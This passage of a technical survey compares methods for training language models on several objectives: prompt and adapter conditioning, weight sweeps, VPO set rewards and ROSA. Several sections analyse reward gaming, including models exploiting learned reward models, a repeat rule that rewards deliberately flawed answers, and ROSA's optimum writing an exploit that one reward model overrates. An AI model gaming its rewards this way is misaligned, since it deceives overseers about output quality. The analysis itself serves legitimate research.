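Gupta and colleagues trained two sizes of Google's PaLM 2 and tested each at eleven weightings from (0, 1) to (1, 0). MO-ODPO's front dominated those of all the baselines except the merged specialists, which reached further at the extremes. Because a model can learn to exploit the reward models it is trained on, they also had another language model, Gemini 1.0 Ultra, compare 1,000 responses at weightings of (0.8, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.8). A method won a comparison only if it was better on one objective and no worse on the other. MO-ODPO's win rate was 3 to 15 percent higher than those of the other methods. Its margin was smallest against a policy that received the same prefix but was trained with an ordinary policy gradient, so the prefix probably accounts for much of the improvement.

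The distribution of the weights affected the two tasks in opposite ways. For the chat assistant, a small Dirichlet parameter α, which favours extreme weightings, produced a model that was either helpful or harmless but could not balance the two. For summaries, a large α produced nearly the same trade-off whatever the prompt asked for. The best values of α were 1.0 for chat and 0.7 for summaries. No single value is reliable for every task, so a trainer should try at least two or three.

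The policy also took time to learn to respond to its weights. On summaries, the eleven results were close together after one pass over the data and spread out considerably with further training, so a short run can make a working method look like a failure.

### The maze policy that ignored its weights

Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues tested a prompt-conditioned version of GRPO on Maze, where collecting gold conflicts with collecting diamonds. They added the weights on reaching the exit, collecting gold, collecting diamonds and avoiding lava to the prompt, and told the model to maximise its weighted score. After training, they tested the model with the target weighting w* in the prompt, and again with random weightings.

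The best of three routes scored 0.205 under w* in both cases, and so did the best of six. More samples did not help, so the model was apparently writing the same kind of route every time. The weighting in the prompt made no difference either, so the model was not using it. VPO scored 0.512 with three routes and 0.576 with six.

This is weaker evidence against conditioning than it looks, because the model had little opportunity to learn how to use the weighting. It trained on 1,000 mazes three times in batches of 128, which makes about two dozen training steps. Each maze also kept one fixed weighting throughout, so the model never trained on the same maze under two weightings. By contrast, Envelope Q-learning relearns every stored step under many weightings, and MO-ODPO draws a new weighting each time a prompt comes up.

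The reward adds another difficulty, because a route that misses the exit scores zero on every objective, so any route that reaches the exit beats it under every weighting. A route that reaches the exit and avoids lava scores at least 0.5 under w*. If the model's successful routes avoided lava, it reached the exit in at most 41 percent of the mazes. At that stage, most of what it had to learn was the same for all weightings.

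Ignoring the weights doesn't explain the low score either. The training differed from that of Random-w, the baseline with hidden random weights, only in the extra lines in the prompt. A model that ignored those lines should have done about as well as Random-w, whose best of three runs was 0.414. This model scored half that, and less than the untrained model with the ordinary prompt (0.341). The extra lines may have confused a small model, or the single run may have been unlucky. Testing the untrained model with the extra lines would help distinguish these explanations.

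VPO learned useful routes from the same mazes in the same number of passes, so the result favours VPO when training is short. It doesn't rule out that a model can learn to follow weights in a prompt. Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues conclude only that access to the weighting does not necessarily lead to distinct behaviour, which seems right.

They also ran conditioned GRPO on UltraFeedback, a set of general chat prompts with five reward components, and it trained normally. Its best of 50 responses scored 0.767, against 0.779 for plain GRPO and 0.741 for the untrained model. But the five components nearly always gave the higher score to the same response, so a model could have gained little on this task by following the weights.

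### Weights in the parameters

Newer experiments with GRPO suggest that weights in a prompt do have some effect, and that mixing parameters has much more. Karouzos and Aletras (2026), in *Steerable Multi-Objective Group-Relative Preference Optimization with Jointly Trained Low-Rank Adapters*, introduce a method called LambdaMix. It freezes the original model and trains one adapter per objective, a small set of extra parameters that is added to each layer. For a weighting w, a layer with original parameters $W_0$ uses

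$$W(w) = W_0 + c\,(w_1 B_1A_1 + \dots + w_d B_dA_d),$$

where each product $B_iA_i$ is one adapter and c is a constant. The mixed model writes a group of responses. LambdaMix normalises each reward within the group, weights the rewards by the same w and updates all the adapters that took part. Training starts at equal weights and gradually moves out to more extreme ones.

A rewarded soup also mixes parameters, but only after the specialists have finished training. LambdaMix trains its adapters as mixtures, so they can learn to work together at intermediate weightings. On Qwen3.5-9B, varying the mixture and the reward together, with the same w for both, gave wider ranges of scores than varying only one of them. This fits the averaging identity, since a fixed mixture trained on varying rewards never receives the weighting.

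Karouzos and Aletras measured how much helpfulness and harmlessness scores changed across eleven weightings of the two rewards. For Qwen3.5-9B, the range between the highest and lowest average helpfulness scores was 1.931 with LambdaMix and 0.300 with weights in the prompt. For harmlessness, the ranges were 1.982 and 0.379. Putting weights in the prompt was still the most responsive of the four other conditioned methods on that model. LambdaMix's advantage makes sense because changing the weighting changes its parameters directly, whereas a model given the weights in its prompt has to learn what the numbers mean.

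LambdaMix had higher scores as well as a wider range. At equal weights it scored 5.586 for helpfulness and 8.487 for harmlessness, compared with 5.380 and 8.164 for the prompt-conditioned model. It also beat all ten separately trained specialists on both scores. In principle a specialist can do at least as well at its own weighting, so this gap probably reflects how well the individual training runs went. LambdaMix's advantage varies between models. On the smaller Qwen3-4B, its range for harmlessness was 0.319, barely above the 0.296 of the next most responsive method. On Olmo 3 7B, a method that routes between separately trained adapters had the higher hypervolume.

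For a few conflicting objectives, adapters currently look like the better way to condition a model trained with GRPO. A prompt is much easier to deploy because every user shares the same parameters, and it may be enough if users need only modest adjustments. Neither method is practical when the objectives are dozens of software tests, because few users could state a weight for each test and LambdaMix would need an adapter for each test.

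### Testing whether the weights matter

Anyone who trains a conditioned policy should sweep the weights before relying on it. With two objectives, they can run the policy on the same held-out prompts at weights from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, and average the reward vectors at each setting. Karouzos and Aletras summarise the results for each objective with two numbers. The first is the span, which is the difference between the highest and lowest average scores, and the second is the number of reversals, where the objective's score falls although its weight has gone up.

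A perfect policy has no reversals under a weighted sum, and this holds for any number of objectives. Suppose J is the best average reward vector at weighting w. Now add an amount c to weight i, leave the ratios between the other weights alone, and let J′ be the new best vector. (Rescaling the weights to sum to 1 does not change which vector is best.) Each vector is at least as good as the other under its own weighting:

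$$w\cdot J \ge w\cdot J', \qquad w\cdot J' + cJ'_i \ge w\cdot J + cJ_i.$$

Adding the two inequalities gives $J'_i \ge J_i$, so a reversal indicates imperfect training or sampling noise. On Qwen3.5-9B, LambdaMix had one reversal in helpfulness and none in harmlessness, out of ten steps each. The prompt-conditioned model had three in helpfulness and two in harmlessness. Repeating the sweep with new samples shows how much the averages change by chance, which helps in judging whether a small span or a single reversal is meaningful.

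A policy can be working correctly even if its answer stays the same over parts of the sweep. In the four-program example, a perfect policy changes its answer only at p = 0.3 and p = 0.7, so most steps in the sweep should produce no change. The sweep has to include the extremes, where the answers are most likely to differ.

A policy can also shift in the right direction as the weights change and still choose the wrong output for some weightings. Suppose it writes C up to p = 0.6 and D above that. Its score on large inputs rises from 0.7 to 0.8 and never falls as p increases. But at p = 0.7, D is worth 0.65 and C is worth 0.7, so a user with that weighting would do better to enter 0.5 and get C. Scoring the results from every setting under every weighting reveals the error, because the policy should do best under each weighting when it receives that same weighting.

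If the conditioned policy's reward vectors hardly change with the weights, it helps to train two separate policies, one at each extreme of the weighting. If their vectors are also similar, either the objectives agree or the model cannot yet reach the specialised solutions, and the conditioning is not the cause. If their vectors are far apart, the conditioned policy has failed to use its input, and the next things to try are longer training, fresh weightings for each prompt or a mixture of adapters.

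## Training a model to write a set of answers

Set-level scoring needs a model that produces several answers to choose from. In Vector Policy Optimization (VPO), the method of Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, the model writes all the answers in a single output, so each can depend on the ones before it.

### How VPO scores an output

The prompt asks for m different answers, each between its own numbered tags. In the maze task, for example, it asks for brief reasoning followed by three "genuinely different routes". A grader scores each answer separately, which gives m reward vectors. The trainer then draws random weightings and, under each one, keeps only the highest weighted score in the set. The reward for a set S is the average of these highest scores:

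$$R(S) = \mathbb{E}_{w \sim \mathrm{Dir}(\alpha)}\Big[\max_{y \in S} w \cdot r(y)\Big].$$

In practice the trainer estimates this average from K draws:

$$\hat{R}(S) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \max_{y \in S} w^{(k)} \cdot r(y).$$

All outputs for the same prompt share the same K weightings. GRPO compares the outputs' rewards and applies each output's advantage to every token in it.

```
for each prompt in the batch:
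    draw K weightings w_1 ... w_K from the Dirichlet distribution
    for each of n outputs:
        let the model write m answers, one after another
        grade them, giving reward vectors r_1 ... r_m
        R = average over k of (max over j of w_k · r_j)
    for each of the n outputs:
        advantage = (R − mean of the n rewards) / their standard deviation
        give this advantage to every token of the output
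update the policy with the usual GRPO loss
```

Suppose a group contains four outputs, each with three programs from the running example. With enough draws, the rewards and advantages are as follows.

| Programs in the output | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| C, C, C | 0.700 | −1.03 |
| C, D, D | 0.710 | −0.74 |
| A, C, C | 0.745 | +0.25 |
| A, B, C | 0.790 | +1.53 |

The update favours the output with three specialised programs. If the trainer scored each set by its best program at equal weights only, all four outputs would score 0.70, because each contains C. Every advantage would be zero, so the model would learn nothing from the group.

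Scoring the outputs with the same drawn weightings makes the comparison more reliable. The set A, B, C scores at least as high as A, C, C under every weighting, so it can never rank lower when the draws are shared. If each output had a single draw of its own, A, B, C would rank lower about 21 percent of the time, because A, C, C would have received a more favourable weighting.

Writing the answers in one output also helps the model avoid repeating itself. A model that samples three separate answers, each equally likely to be A, B or C, produces all three programs only 22 percent of the time and earns an average set reward of 0.736. A model that conditions on the A and B it has already written can write C next and earn 0.79 every time. However, the model has to write a single output from start to finish, while a server can produce separate samples in parallel.

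### Multi-answer training under a fixed reward

The idea of training a model to write several answers in one output comes from Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Reaching Beyond the Mode*. They were interested in questions with several correct answers, or with too little information to settle on one. A patient's symptoms, for instance, may fit pneumonia, bronchitis and tuberculosis. Their reward is the number of answers in the set that are correct:

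$$R(S) = \sum_{y \in S} \mathbf{1}[y \text{ is correct}].$$

To stop the model from earning this reward more than once for the same answer, the method sets the output's whole reward to zero if any two answers match.

One experiment used a medical dataset where each case has a list of plausible diagnoses. It compared three answers from a single output of a multi-answer model with three separate samples from a model trained to give one answer. The multi-answer model's diagnoses were on the list 79 percent of the time, against 62 percent for the separate samples. Asking the single-answer model for three diagnoses at once gave 67 percent, so most of the gain came from training rather than the prompt. The multi-answer model also used about 57 percent as many tokens, because it didn't have to repeat its reasoning for each answer. Its first diagnosis was less accurate, though, at 42 percent against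 50 percent.

This reward encourages the model to vary its answers when several are correct, or when one is correct and the model is uncertain which. It encourages specialisation much less when the answers have partial scores on several components. In the running example, two copies of C earn a total of 1.40 at equal weights. If repeats earn nothing, the best pair is C and D with 1.25, while A and B earn only 1.00. The rule against repeats makes the model write a different second program, but the reward still favours the one with the next-highest score at equal weights.

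Trivial changes can also satisfy a rule against repeats. Puri and colleagues show three Python functions that their model wrote to check whether two numbers have the same number of digits. One counts digits by repeated division. The other two convert the numbers to text and compare the lengths, and differ only in that one stores the text in variables first. These two still count as unique because the researchers compare the programs' syntax.

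Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues used a version of this method, which they call Multi-RLVR, as a baseline. It removes repeats, then adds up the remaining answers' scores under the target weighting w*. On three of their tasks, including the question-answering task MuSiQue, two answers count as repeats if they have the same reward vector. This rule can reward the model for making an answer worse. A perfect MuSiQue answer scores 1. A second perfect answer counts as a repeat and scores nothing, but a second answer that leaves out one required citation scores 6/7. The highest total therefore comes from one perfect answer and two slightly flawed ones, even though the flawed answers are different without being useful additions.

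VPO gives the model no incentive to add a flawed copy of a perfect answer. A second answer adds to the reward only under weightings where it scores higher than the first, and a flawed copy never does.

### Which sets have the highest reward

Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues prove a proposition about the sets that maximise R for one prompt with a finite number of possible responses. Responses with identical reward vectors count as one, and the Dirichlet parameters can take any positive values. Let $n_s$ be the number of supported solutions.

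- If $m \ge n_s$, every optimal set contains all the supported solutions. It therefore contains a best response for every weighting, including w*.
- If $m < n_s$, every optimal set consists of m different responses, and at least one optimal set contains only supported solutions. Allowing one more answer would strictly raise the highest possible reward.

The first part holds because, under every weighting, some supported solution is best or tied for best. A set with all the supported solutions therefore always contains a best possible response, and no set can do better than that. If a set lacks one of them, it does worse over the range of weightings where only the missing solution is best. The Dirichlet distribution gives every such range a positive probability, so the omission lowers the average.

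The same argument shows that a repeated answer wastes a place when $m < n_s$, since replacing it with a missing supported solution would improve the set. The set also never needs an unsupported solution such as D. For any unsupported solution, some mixture of supported ones has an average reward vector that is at least as high on every component. For D, one such mixture is A a third of the time and C otherwise. Suppose we start with the pair B and D, which earns 0.713, and replace D with a random draw from that mixture. Under each weighting, the expected best score cannot fall, because the average of a maximum is at least as large as the maximum of the averages. So at least one of the possible replacements must be at least as good as D. Here both are better, since B with A earns 0.75 and B with C earns 0.745.

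This result concerns the best possible sets and does not show that training will find them. GRPO can only reinforce sets that the model already writes occasionally, so it cannot reinforce B if the model never writes it.

The proposition also predicts variety only when no single response is best on every objective. Most programming problems have a program that passes every test. That program is the only supported solution, so $n_s = 1$, and any set that contains it is optimal, whatever else is in the set. In mazes, collecting gold conflicts with collecting diamonds, so no single response is best at both.

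Variety can still be useful on programming problems, for a reason the proposition doesn't cover. The model doesn't know in advance which of its programs will pass. Suppose it has two ideas, exactly one of which works, and each is equally likely to be right. Trying both gets a reward of 1 every time, while trying the same one twice gets 0.5 on average. But a fixed weighting gives the same incentive if only the best answer counts. Random weights add a further incentive when the ideas pass different tests, because they also reward the model for keeping programs that are only partly right.

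### Too few places in the set

The running example has three supported solutions, A, B and C. With one place, the best choice is C, which earns 0.70. With two places, the best set is A and B, which excludes C. With three, the best set is A, B and C, which earns 0.79, and a fourth place adds nothing.

| Pair | Average best score under random weights | Best score at equal weights |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.750 | 0.50 |
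| A and C | 0.745 | 0.70 |
| B and C | 0.745 | 0.70 |
| B and D | 0.713 | 0.55 |
| C and D | 0.710 | 0.70 |
| A and D | 0.590 | 0.55 |

The pair A and B has the highest reward under random weights, by 0.005, but at equal weights it scores 0.20 less than any pair with C. If equal weights are the target, a model that learns the highest-reward set leaves out C, the best answer for that target. Better coverage can therefore reduce performance under the target weights w* when the set holds fewer answers than there are supported solutions. This matters less if a later search can combine A and B into a better program.

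The simplest remedy is to train for a larger set, but longer outputs take more computation. Another is to draw weights nearer the middle. With a Dirichlet parameter of 2 instead of 1, the pair A and C scores 0.72 and the pair A and B scores 0.69. A trainer who knows the target weighting, w*, could also include it among the draws. Replacing 3 of 100 random draws with w* would be enough, on average, to put A and C ahead. VPO draws all its weightings from the uniform distribution, so it has neither of the last two safeguards.

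Choosing the answers one at a time would also keep C. A greedy method starts with the answer with the highest average score, then repeatedly adds whichever answer raises the set's reward most. It would choose C, then A or B, then the other. By the averaging identity, its first choice is always a best answer under the mean weighting. The target weighting equalled that mean on most of VPO's tasks, so on those tasks a greedy set would always contain a best available answer for the target.

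The greedy method loses little coverage. Its pair earns 0.745, or 99 percent of the best possible. Emmerich (2026), in *Three-Objective Integral R2 Subset Selection*, proves a general guarantee for a closely related measure, the best Chebyshev score averaged over all weightings. Greedy selection achieves at least $1 - 1/e$, or about 63 percent, of the largest possible improvement over a fixed poor starting point. The proof uses diminishing returns, since an answer adds less to a set that already has good answers for the same weightings. In the running example, C adds 0.245 to a set that contains only A, but 0.04 to one that contains A and B. The same argument works for weighted sums, because it requires only that each weighting is scored by the best answer in the set.

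Emmerich proves that finding the exact best set is NP-hard for the Chebyshev measure with three objectives, so no known method solves every large instance efficiently. *Finding Average Regret Ratio Minimizing Set in Database* (2018) reaches a similar conclusion for choosing a few database entries to suit users with randomly distributed preferences. Small cases are still manageable, since a computer can check all 4,060 possible sets of three from 30 graded candidates. But the language model has to produce a good set before the answers are scored, so a near-optimal set is a more realistic aim than the optimum in the proposition.

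### The settings and the evidence for them

Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues used almost the same settings on every task. They tested alternatives for only one of the four settings below, the number of weightings.

| Setting | Value | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Answers per output (m) | 3 | No other value tested |
| Outputs per prompt (n) | 8 | No other value tested for VPO |
| Weightings per prompt (K) | 100 | Similar results from 4 upwards on MuSiQue |
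| Dirichlet parameter (α) | 1 | No other value tested |

Some evidence for larger sets comes from Puri and colleagues, who used a fixed reward to train models to write between two and five diagnoses and found training stable throughout. The share of correct diagnoses fell from 78 to 62 percent as the sets grew, but the average number of correct diagnoses per set rose from about 1.6 to 3.1. They sampled 32 outputs per prompt, four times as many as VPO, and left out GRPO's division by the standard deviation. So their results do not show whether VPO would remain stable with five answers and eight outputs per prompt.

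With three answers in each of eight outputs, the grader scores 24 answers per prompt, three times as many as in ordinary GRPO with the same number of outputs. This can add a lot of computation when grading means running many software tests. To make room for the extra answers, VPO's output limit was at least twice that of the single-answer methods on all four smaller tasks. For competitive programming, however, the limit was 4,096 tokens for both VPO and GRPO, so VPO had to fit three programs into the space GRPO had for one.

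The trainer reads only the first m numbered answers and ignores any others. A missing or unreadable answer gets a reward vector of zeros, and so does the second copy of a repeated answer. Zeroing the copy doesn't change VPO's reward, because the first copy already counts and no score is below zero. VPO therefore has no separate penalty for repetition, and a repeat only takes a place that a more useful answer could have taken. In the method of Puri and colleagues, one repeat forfeits the whole reward.

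Scoring missing or unreadable answers as zero works only if rewards are never negative, but many learned reward models give negative scores. If every readable answer scored below zero, a missing answer would be the best in the set, and VPO would train the model to leave places empty. Trainers can avoid this by first shifting each reward component above zero, or by giving missing and unreadable answers the lowest possible score.

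### How many weightings to draw

Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues retrained VPO on MuSiQue with four values of K and kept everything else the same. The table gives the expected score of the best of 1, 3 and 30 candidates under w*.

| Measure | K = 1 | K = 4 | K = 16 | K = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| best@1 | 0.529 | 0.666 | 0.682 | 0.660 |
| best@3 | 0.622 | 0.769 | 0.775 | 0.764 |
| best@30 | 0.688 | 0.864 | 0.862 | 0.860 |

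A single weighting worked badly, with a best@30 below the 0.728 that plain GRPO reached in the main experiment, although the two results come from separate runs. From K = 4 upwards, the differences are small enough to be chance, since each value of K had only one training run.

The running example suggests why a few draws help so much. The sets A, B, C and A, C, C score differently only when the weighting favours B, which happens in 30 percent of draws. With one draw they tie 70 percent of the time, so comparing them usually gives no information about whether B was worth writing. With four draws they tie 24 percent of the time, and with sixteen they almost never tie.

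Even 100 draws cannot reliably rank sets whose rewards are very close. The pair A and B should score 0.005 higher than the pair A and C, but estimates from 100 draws put them in the right order only about two times in three. GRPO then divides by the standard deviation, which can turn this small and uncertain gap into a large advantage. In the example, such mistakes are harmless and may help to preserve C.

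Drawing more weightings takes almost no extra time. Increasing the number of draws, K, from 1 to 100 lengthened the advantage calculation from 0.031 to 0.043 seconds, in a training step of about 117 seconds. There is little reason to keep K small, especially on tasks where a specialist answer is rarely the best one. If an answer is best in 1 percent of draws, four draws will miss it 96 percent of the time and 100 draws will miss it 37 percent of the time.

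### What the set reward leaves out

The reward depends only on which answers are in the set, so a model gets the same 0.79 whether it writes C first or last. A system that uses only the first answer may therefore get A, which scores 0.5 at equal weights. A small bonus for the first answer's score under w* could correct this, but VPO has no such term. Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues recommend VPO only for systems that search through several candidates, and acknowledge that it does worse with a single attempt.

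VPO also has this limitation of weighted sums, so adding D to a set that contains A, B and C does not raise the set's score. This doesn't matter when the user only wants a program that passes every test, because such a program has the highest possible score under every weighting.

VPO also assigns one reward to the whole output, regardless of which answers earned it. *Emergence of Exploration in Policy Gradient Reinforcement Learning via Retrying* (2026) classes VPO's objective as a special case of ReMax, which maximises the expected best result of several attempts when the reward is uncertain. In VPO, that best result is the reward for the whole output. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) proves that GRPO gives every token in an output the same advantage when the reward depends only on the finished output. In the earlier group, the output A,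 C, C had an advantage of +0.25, so the update makes the second C more likely, just as it does A, although the second C added nothing.

Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CASI*, point out that applying a set's reward to the whole output gives a valid estimate of the gradient of the expected set reward. Over many samples, outputs with B in place of the second C get a higher reward on average, so the model can still learn to replace the second C. But the reward combines the effects of all the answers, so separating them takes more samples.

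Cheng and colleagues measured how much this can matter in an advertising system, where a model writes five search queries and receives one reward for the pooled results. Their method stores each query's results, scores all 31 non-empty combinations of queries with a fixed evaluator, and calculates each query's average contribution. It then raises the advantage of queries that contributed more and lowers that of the others. Across five training runs, the average value on held-out requests was 66.7 with this method and 43.3 with one shared advantage. The model scored 60.3 before reinforcement learning, so training with a shared advantage made it worse. The evaluator used in training only approximated the auction that produced these scores, so its errors may explain some of the drop. VPO's graders usually score the actual task, and its sets are smaller, so the problem is probably milder for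 VPO.

VPO could calculate separate credit for each answer with little extra computation, since the trainer already has every answer's reward vector. The difficulty is dividing the credit. If the set is A, C, C, a rule that credits each answer with the reward lost by removing it would give both copies of C nothing, even though removing both would lower the set's reward. Crediting each answer with what it adds to those before it avoids this, giving A 0.5, the first C 0.245 and the second C nothing. ROSA, which samples its answers independently, already gives each answer its own credit.

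## Training independent samples against random rewards

Randomized Objectives, Set Actions (ROSA), GX-Chen and colleagues' method, samples each answer in a set separately, as ordinary GRPO does, instead of generating the whole set in a single output. It then scores the answers together and gives each one credit only for what it adds to the set.

### Credit for raising the best score

For each prompt, ROSA samples n independent answers and K reward functions. The group's score under each function is the highest reward that any of its answers earns:

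$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y_1,\dots,y_n \sim \pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{R \sim \rho}\Big[\max_{1 \le i \le n} R(y_i)\Big],$$

where ρ is the distribution of reward functions. If each function is a randomly weighted sum of reward components, the set score is the same as in VPO. An answer's credit is the amount by which the best score would fall without it, averaged over the sampled functions:

$$c_i = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\Big[\max_{j} R_k(y_j) - \max_{j \ne i} R_k(y_j)\Big], \qquad \hat g = \sum_{i=1}^{n} c_i\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i).$$

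The second formula is the estimated gradient that updates the policy's parameters θ. Under each function, only the best answer gets credit, equal to its lead over the second best. For example, in a group of A, B and C at p = 0.9, A scores 0.9 and C scores 0.7, so A gets 0.2 and the others get nothing. The credits in the running example, averaged over uniform p, are as follows.

| Sampled answers | Credit for each, in order |
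|---|---|
| C, C, C | 0, 0, 0 |
| A, C, C | 0.045, 0, 0 |
| A, A, C | 0, 0, 0.245 |
| A, B, C | 0.045, 0.045, 0.040 |

In the second group, each copy of C gets no credit because the other is present, but this does not bias training. The subtracted term doesn't depend on answer i, so it leaves the expected gradient unchanged and only reduces the noise. When the policy seldom produces C, most groups that contain C have only one copy, which gets full credit.

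### Why the best policy is a spread

With a single reward function, a policy can get the highest possible best-of-n score by always writing the highest-scoring answer, so varied answers are never necessary. GX-Chen and colleagues point out that every best-of-n objective with one reward therefore has a deterministic optimum.

Now suppose there are several reward functions, each of which gives 1 to a single answer and 0 to all others, and no two accept the same answer. If function j has probability $q_j$ and the policy writes its answer with probability $\pi_j$, the objective is

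$$\sum_j q_j\big[1 - (1-\pi_j)^n\big].$$

The bracket is the chance that at least one of the n samples satisfies function j. Raising $\pi_j$ from 0 to 0.1 helps much more than raising it from 0.8 to 0.9, because by then the group nearly always contains that answer. It therefore pays to move probability towards missing answers until the marginal gain, $n q_j (1-\pi_j)^{n-1}$, is equal for all the answers that the policy still writes. Solving for the shares gives

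$$\pi_j = 1 - \frac{(L-1)\,q_j^{-1/(n-1)}}{\sum_{l=1}^{L} q_l^{-1/(n-1)}},$$

where the functions run from most to least probable and L is the largest number of them for which every share is positive. The remaining answers get no probability. For three functions with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the shares are as follows.

| Samples (n) | Answer for 0.6 | Answer for 0.3 | Answer for 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
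| 2 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.59 | 0.41 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.51 | 0.38 | 0.11 |
| 8 | 0.41 | 0.35 | 0.24 |

With two samples, the optimal policy gives the rare specialist no probability. Raising its probability from zero would increase the objective at a rate of 2 × 0.1 = 0.2, compared with 0.4 for each of the other two answers at the optimum. With enough samples, the rare specialist gets a positive probability, and as n grows, all three probabilities approach one third. If the reward functions are equally likely, an equal split is optimal for any n of at least 2.

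GX-Chen and colleagues say this diversity does not reduce expected reward. That holds when the functions are equally likely, because every accepted answer then has the same average reward. In the table, however, diversity does lower expected reward. With four samples, a single answer satisfies a randomly drawn function 43 percent of the time, while a policy that always wrote the most popular answer would do so 60 percent of the time.

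The formula applies only when rewards are binary and each reward function has its own single best answer. The running example doesn't meet these conditions because programs earn partial scores, but the optimum is still easy to calculate.

| Samples (n) | Share of A | Share of B | Share of C | Average best score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 14% | 14% | 73% | 0.712 |
| 3 | 26% | 26% | 48% | 0.741 |
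| 8 | 34% | 34% | 33% | 0.785 |

With few samples, the policy mostly writes C, which is decent under every weighting. Specialised answers become worthwhile once there are enough samples to include several kinds of answer.

Large groups, however, leave little signal to learn from near the optimum, because a binary function gives credit only when exactly one answer in the group satisfies it. With three equally common specialists, this happens for a given function in 44 percent of groups of three but only 16 percent of groups of eight. For K equally likely functions, GX-Chen and colleagues suggest keeping n between 2 and 2K. They also offer a variant that replaces the maximum with a softmax, an average that gives higher rewards more weight. With this variant, a second accepted answer still adds something, and an equal split remains optimal for equally likely binary functions.

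### Diversity as a response to uncertainty

GX-Chen and colleagues argue that varied behaviour is the rational response to not knowing the reward. A person who asks for a solution to an equation may want a two-line answer or a full lesson, and it is often unclear from the prompt which they want. If the system can offer several answers, it makes sense to include one for each plausible wish.

The usual ways to preserve variety add a bonus to a single reward. An entropy bonus, like the one in CAPQL, makes the policy write some bad answers too. A diversity bonus that multiplies reward by dissimilarity can rank a policy that writes a correct answer half the time and a worthless one otherwise above a policy that nearly always writes the same correct answer. ROSA gives the worthless answer no credit because that answer never raises the best score. With ROSA, the difficulty is in choosing the reward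 functions, since the policy will vary only in the ways that they distinguish.

Their experiment with two opposed preferences shows the clearest difference from ordinary training. They trained a small transformer from scratch to continue a list of integers, sampling 16 answers per prompt. One reward function gave +1 if all the new integers had the same parity (odd or even) as the last integer in the prompt, −1 if all had the opposite parity, and 0 if they were mixed. The second function was the negative of the first, an extreme case chosen to make the rewards cancel completely. The average reward was therefore zero for every answer, and a model trained by plain policy gradient performed no better than an untrained one. Adding a diversity bonus didn't help, because the bonus multiplied a reward of zero. About half of the ROSA model's single answers satisfied a given preference, and further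 samples included answers satisfying each preference.

The second experiment trained a language model, Gemma 2 2B, on the 7,500 training problems in MATH, a competition mathematics dataset. There were four equally likely reward functions, each giving 1 to a correct solution within its own length range: up to 400 characters, 400 to 1,600, 1,600 to 4,000, or 4,000 to 40,000. Ordinary training produced solutions mostly in the second range. ROSA produced solutions in all four and had the same overall pass@k (the chance that at least one of k samples is correct) as ordinary training.

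The model was rewarded for length, but its longer answers were not necessarily more useful. For one short calculation with complex numbers, GX-Chen and colleagues print a 196-character solution and a 4,245-character one. The long solution repeats the same two steps several times, with general remarks about imaginary numbers in between.

### Eight judges and imperfect rewards

The third experiment used unreliable rewards. Each MATH problem had eight judges, and each judge accepted only its own target answer. Six, three or one of the eight had the right target, and the model was never told which. ROSA was more robust to the noise than ordinary policy gradient and two pessimistic methods, one that trained on the lowest of the eight rewards and one that trained on their mean minus their standard deviation. A ROSA model trained with noisy judges also had a higher pass@k on the AIME 2025 competition,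 although it had not trained on the competition's problems.

The pessimistic methods had little chance of doing well in this design, so the comparison with ordinary policy gradient is more informative. If even one judge is wrong, no answer satisfies all eight, so every answer's lowest reward is zero. With three right judges, the correct answer's rewards have a mean of 0.375 and a standard deviation of 0.48. Subtracting the standard deviation from the mean gives a score of about −0.11, below the zero for an answer that no judge accepts.

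How much ROSA can help depends on whether the wrong judges agree. If three judges are right and the other five share one wrong target, ordinary training favours the wrong answer, while ROSA's optimum for eight samples gives the right answer a 48 percent share. If the five wrong targets all differ, ordinary training favours the right answer, while ROSA's optimum gives it only a 27 percent share. In both cases, someone has to recognise the right answer among the samples.

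Reward models learn to predict human judgements from limited data, so training hard against one of them tends to produce answers that it scores too highly. ROSA guards against this over-optimisation by sampling from several reward models, so that one model's errors don't entirely determine what the policy learns.

But taking the best score is optimistic and can reward exploits. Suppose an honest answer scores 0.7 under all eight reward models, and an exploit scores 1 under one of them and 0 under the rest. A policy trained on the average score would always give the honest answer. The optimal policy under ROSA writes the exploit in 6 percent of samples when it draws two and 40 percent when it draws eight, because the other samples nearly always include an honest answer. ROSA is therefore a reasonable hedge when a reliable check follows, but a poor safeguard when users receive a single unchecked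 answer. It also can't help with errors that all the reward models share.

### ReMax and exploration

The same objective appeared earlier under the name ReMax, in a 2022 preprint about exploration. *Emergence of Exploration in Policy Gradient Reinforcement Learning via Retrying* develops it for games, where an agent must try unfamiliar actions to learn. It argues that trying something new makes sense only if the agent is uncertain and will get another attempt.

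Suppose one of two actions gives a reward of 1 and the other gives 0, and the agent believes with probability 0.75 that the second action gives the 1. With one attempt, it should always choose the second. With two independent attempts, when only the better result counts, the best policy chooses the second 75 percent of the time. With five, it does so 57 percent of the time.

An agent usually can't return to the same position in a game and try again, so ReMax estimates the returns of retries using a network that predicts the value of every action. It credits an action with the average amount by which its return exceeds the best of the other hypothetical attempts. The changes in the network's estimates during training are used to represent uncertainty about the reward. The number of attempts doesn't have to be a whole number, and values between 1.2 and 1.4 gave the best results on four simplified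 Atari games.

On those games, with ten training runs each, ReMax beat versions of PPO, a standard policy-gradient algorithm, including those with bonuses for randomness or novelty. On Craftax, a larger survival game, ReMax earned 11.87 percent of the maximum reward, compared with 9.31 percent for plain PPO and 11.66 to 11.85 percent for PPO with a randomness bonus. Its main benefit on Craftax was therefore removing the need for the bonus.

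Some of this benefit may have little to do with uncertainty. If an answer has probability p and is the only one that earns a reward, the objective with m attempts is $1-(1-p)^m$. For m above 1, this curve flattens as p approaches 1, so the policy still converges on one answer, but more slowly. The researchers acknowledge that their agents' behaviour looked more like added randomness than a deliberate search for information. A best-of-n method can therefore preserve some variety in a language model's answers for a while, even with a single fixed reward.

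### Drawing weights only from the corners

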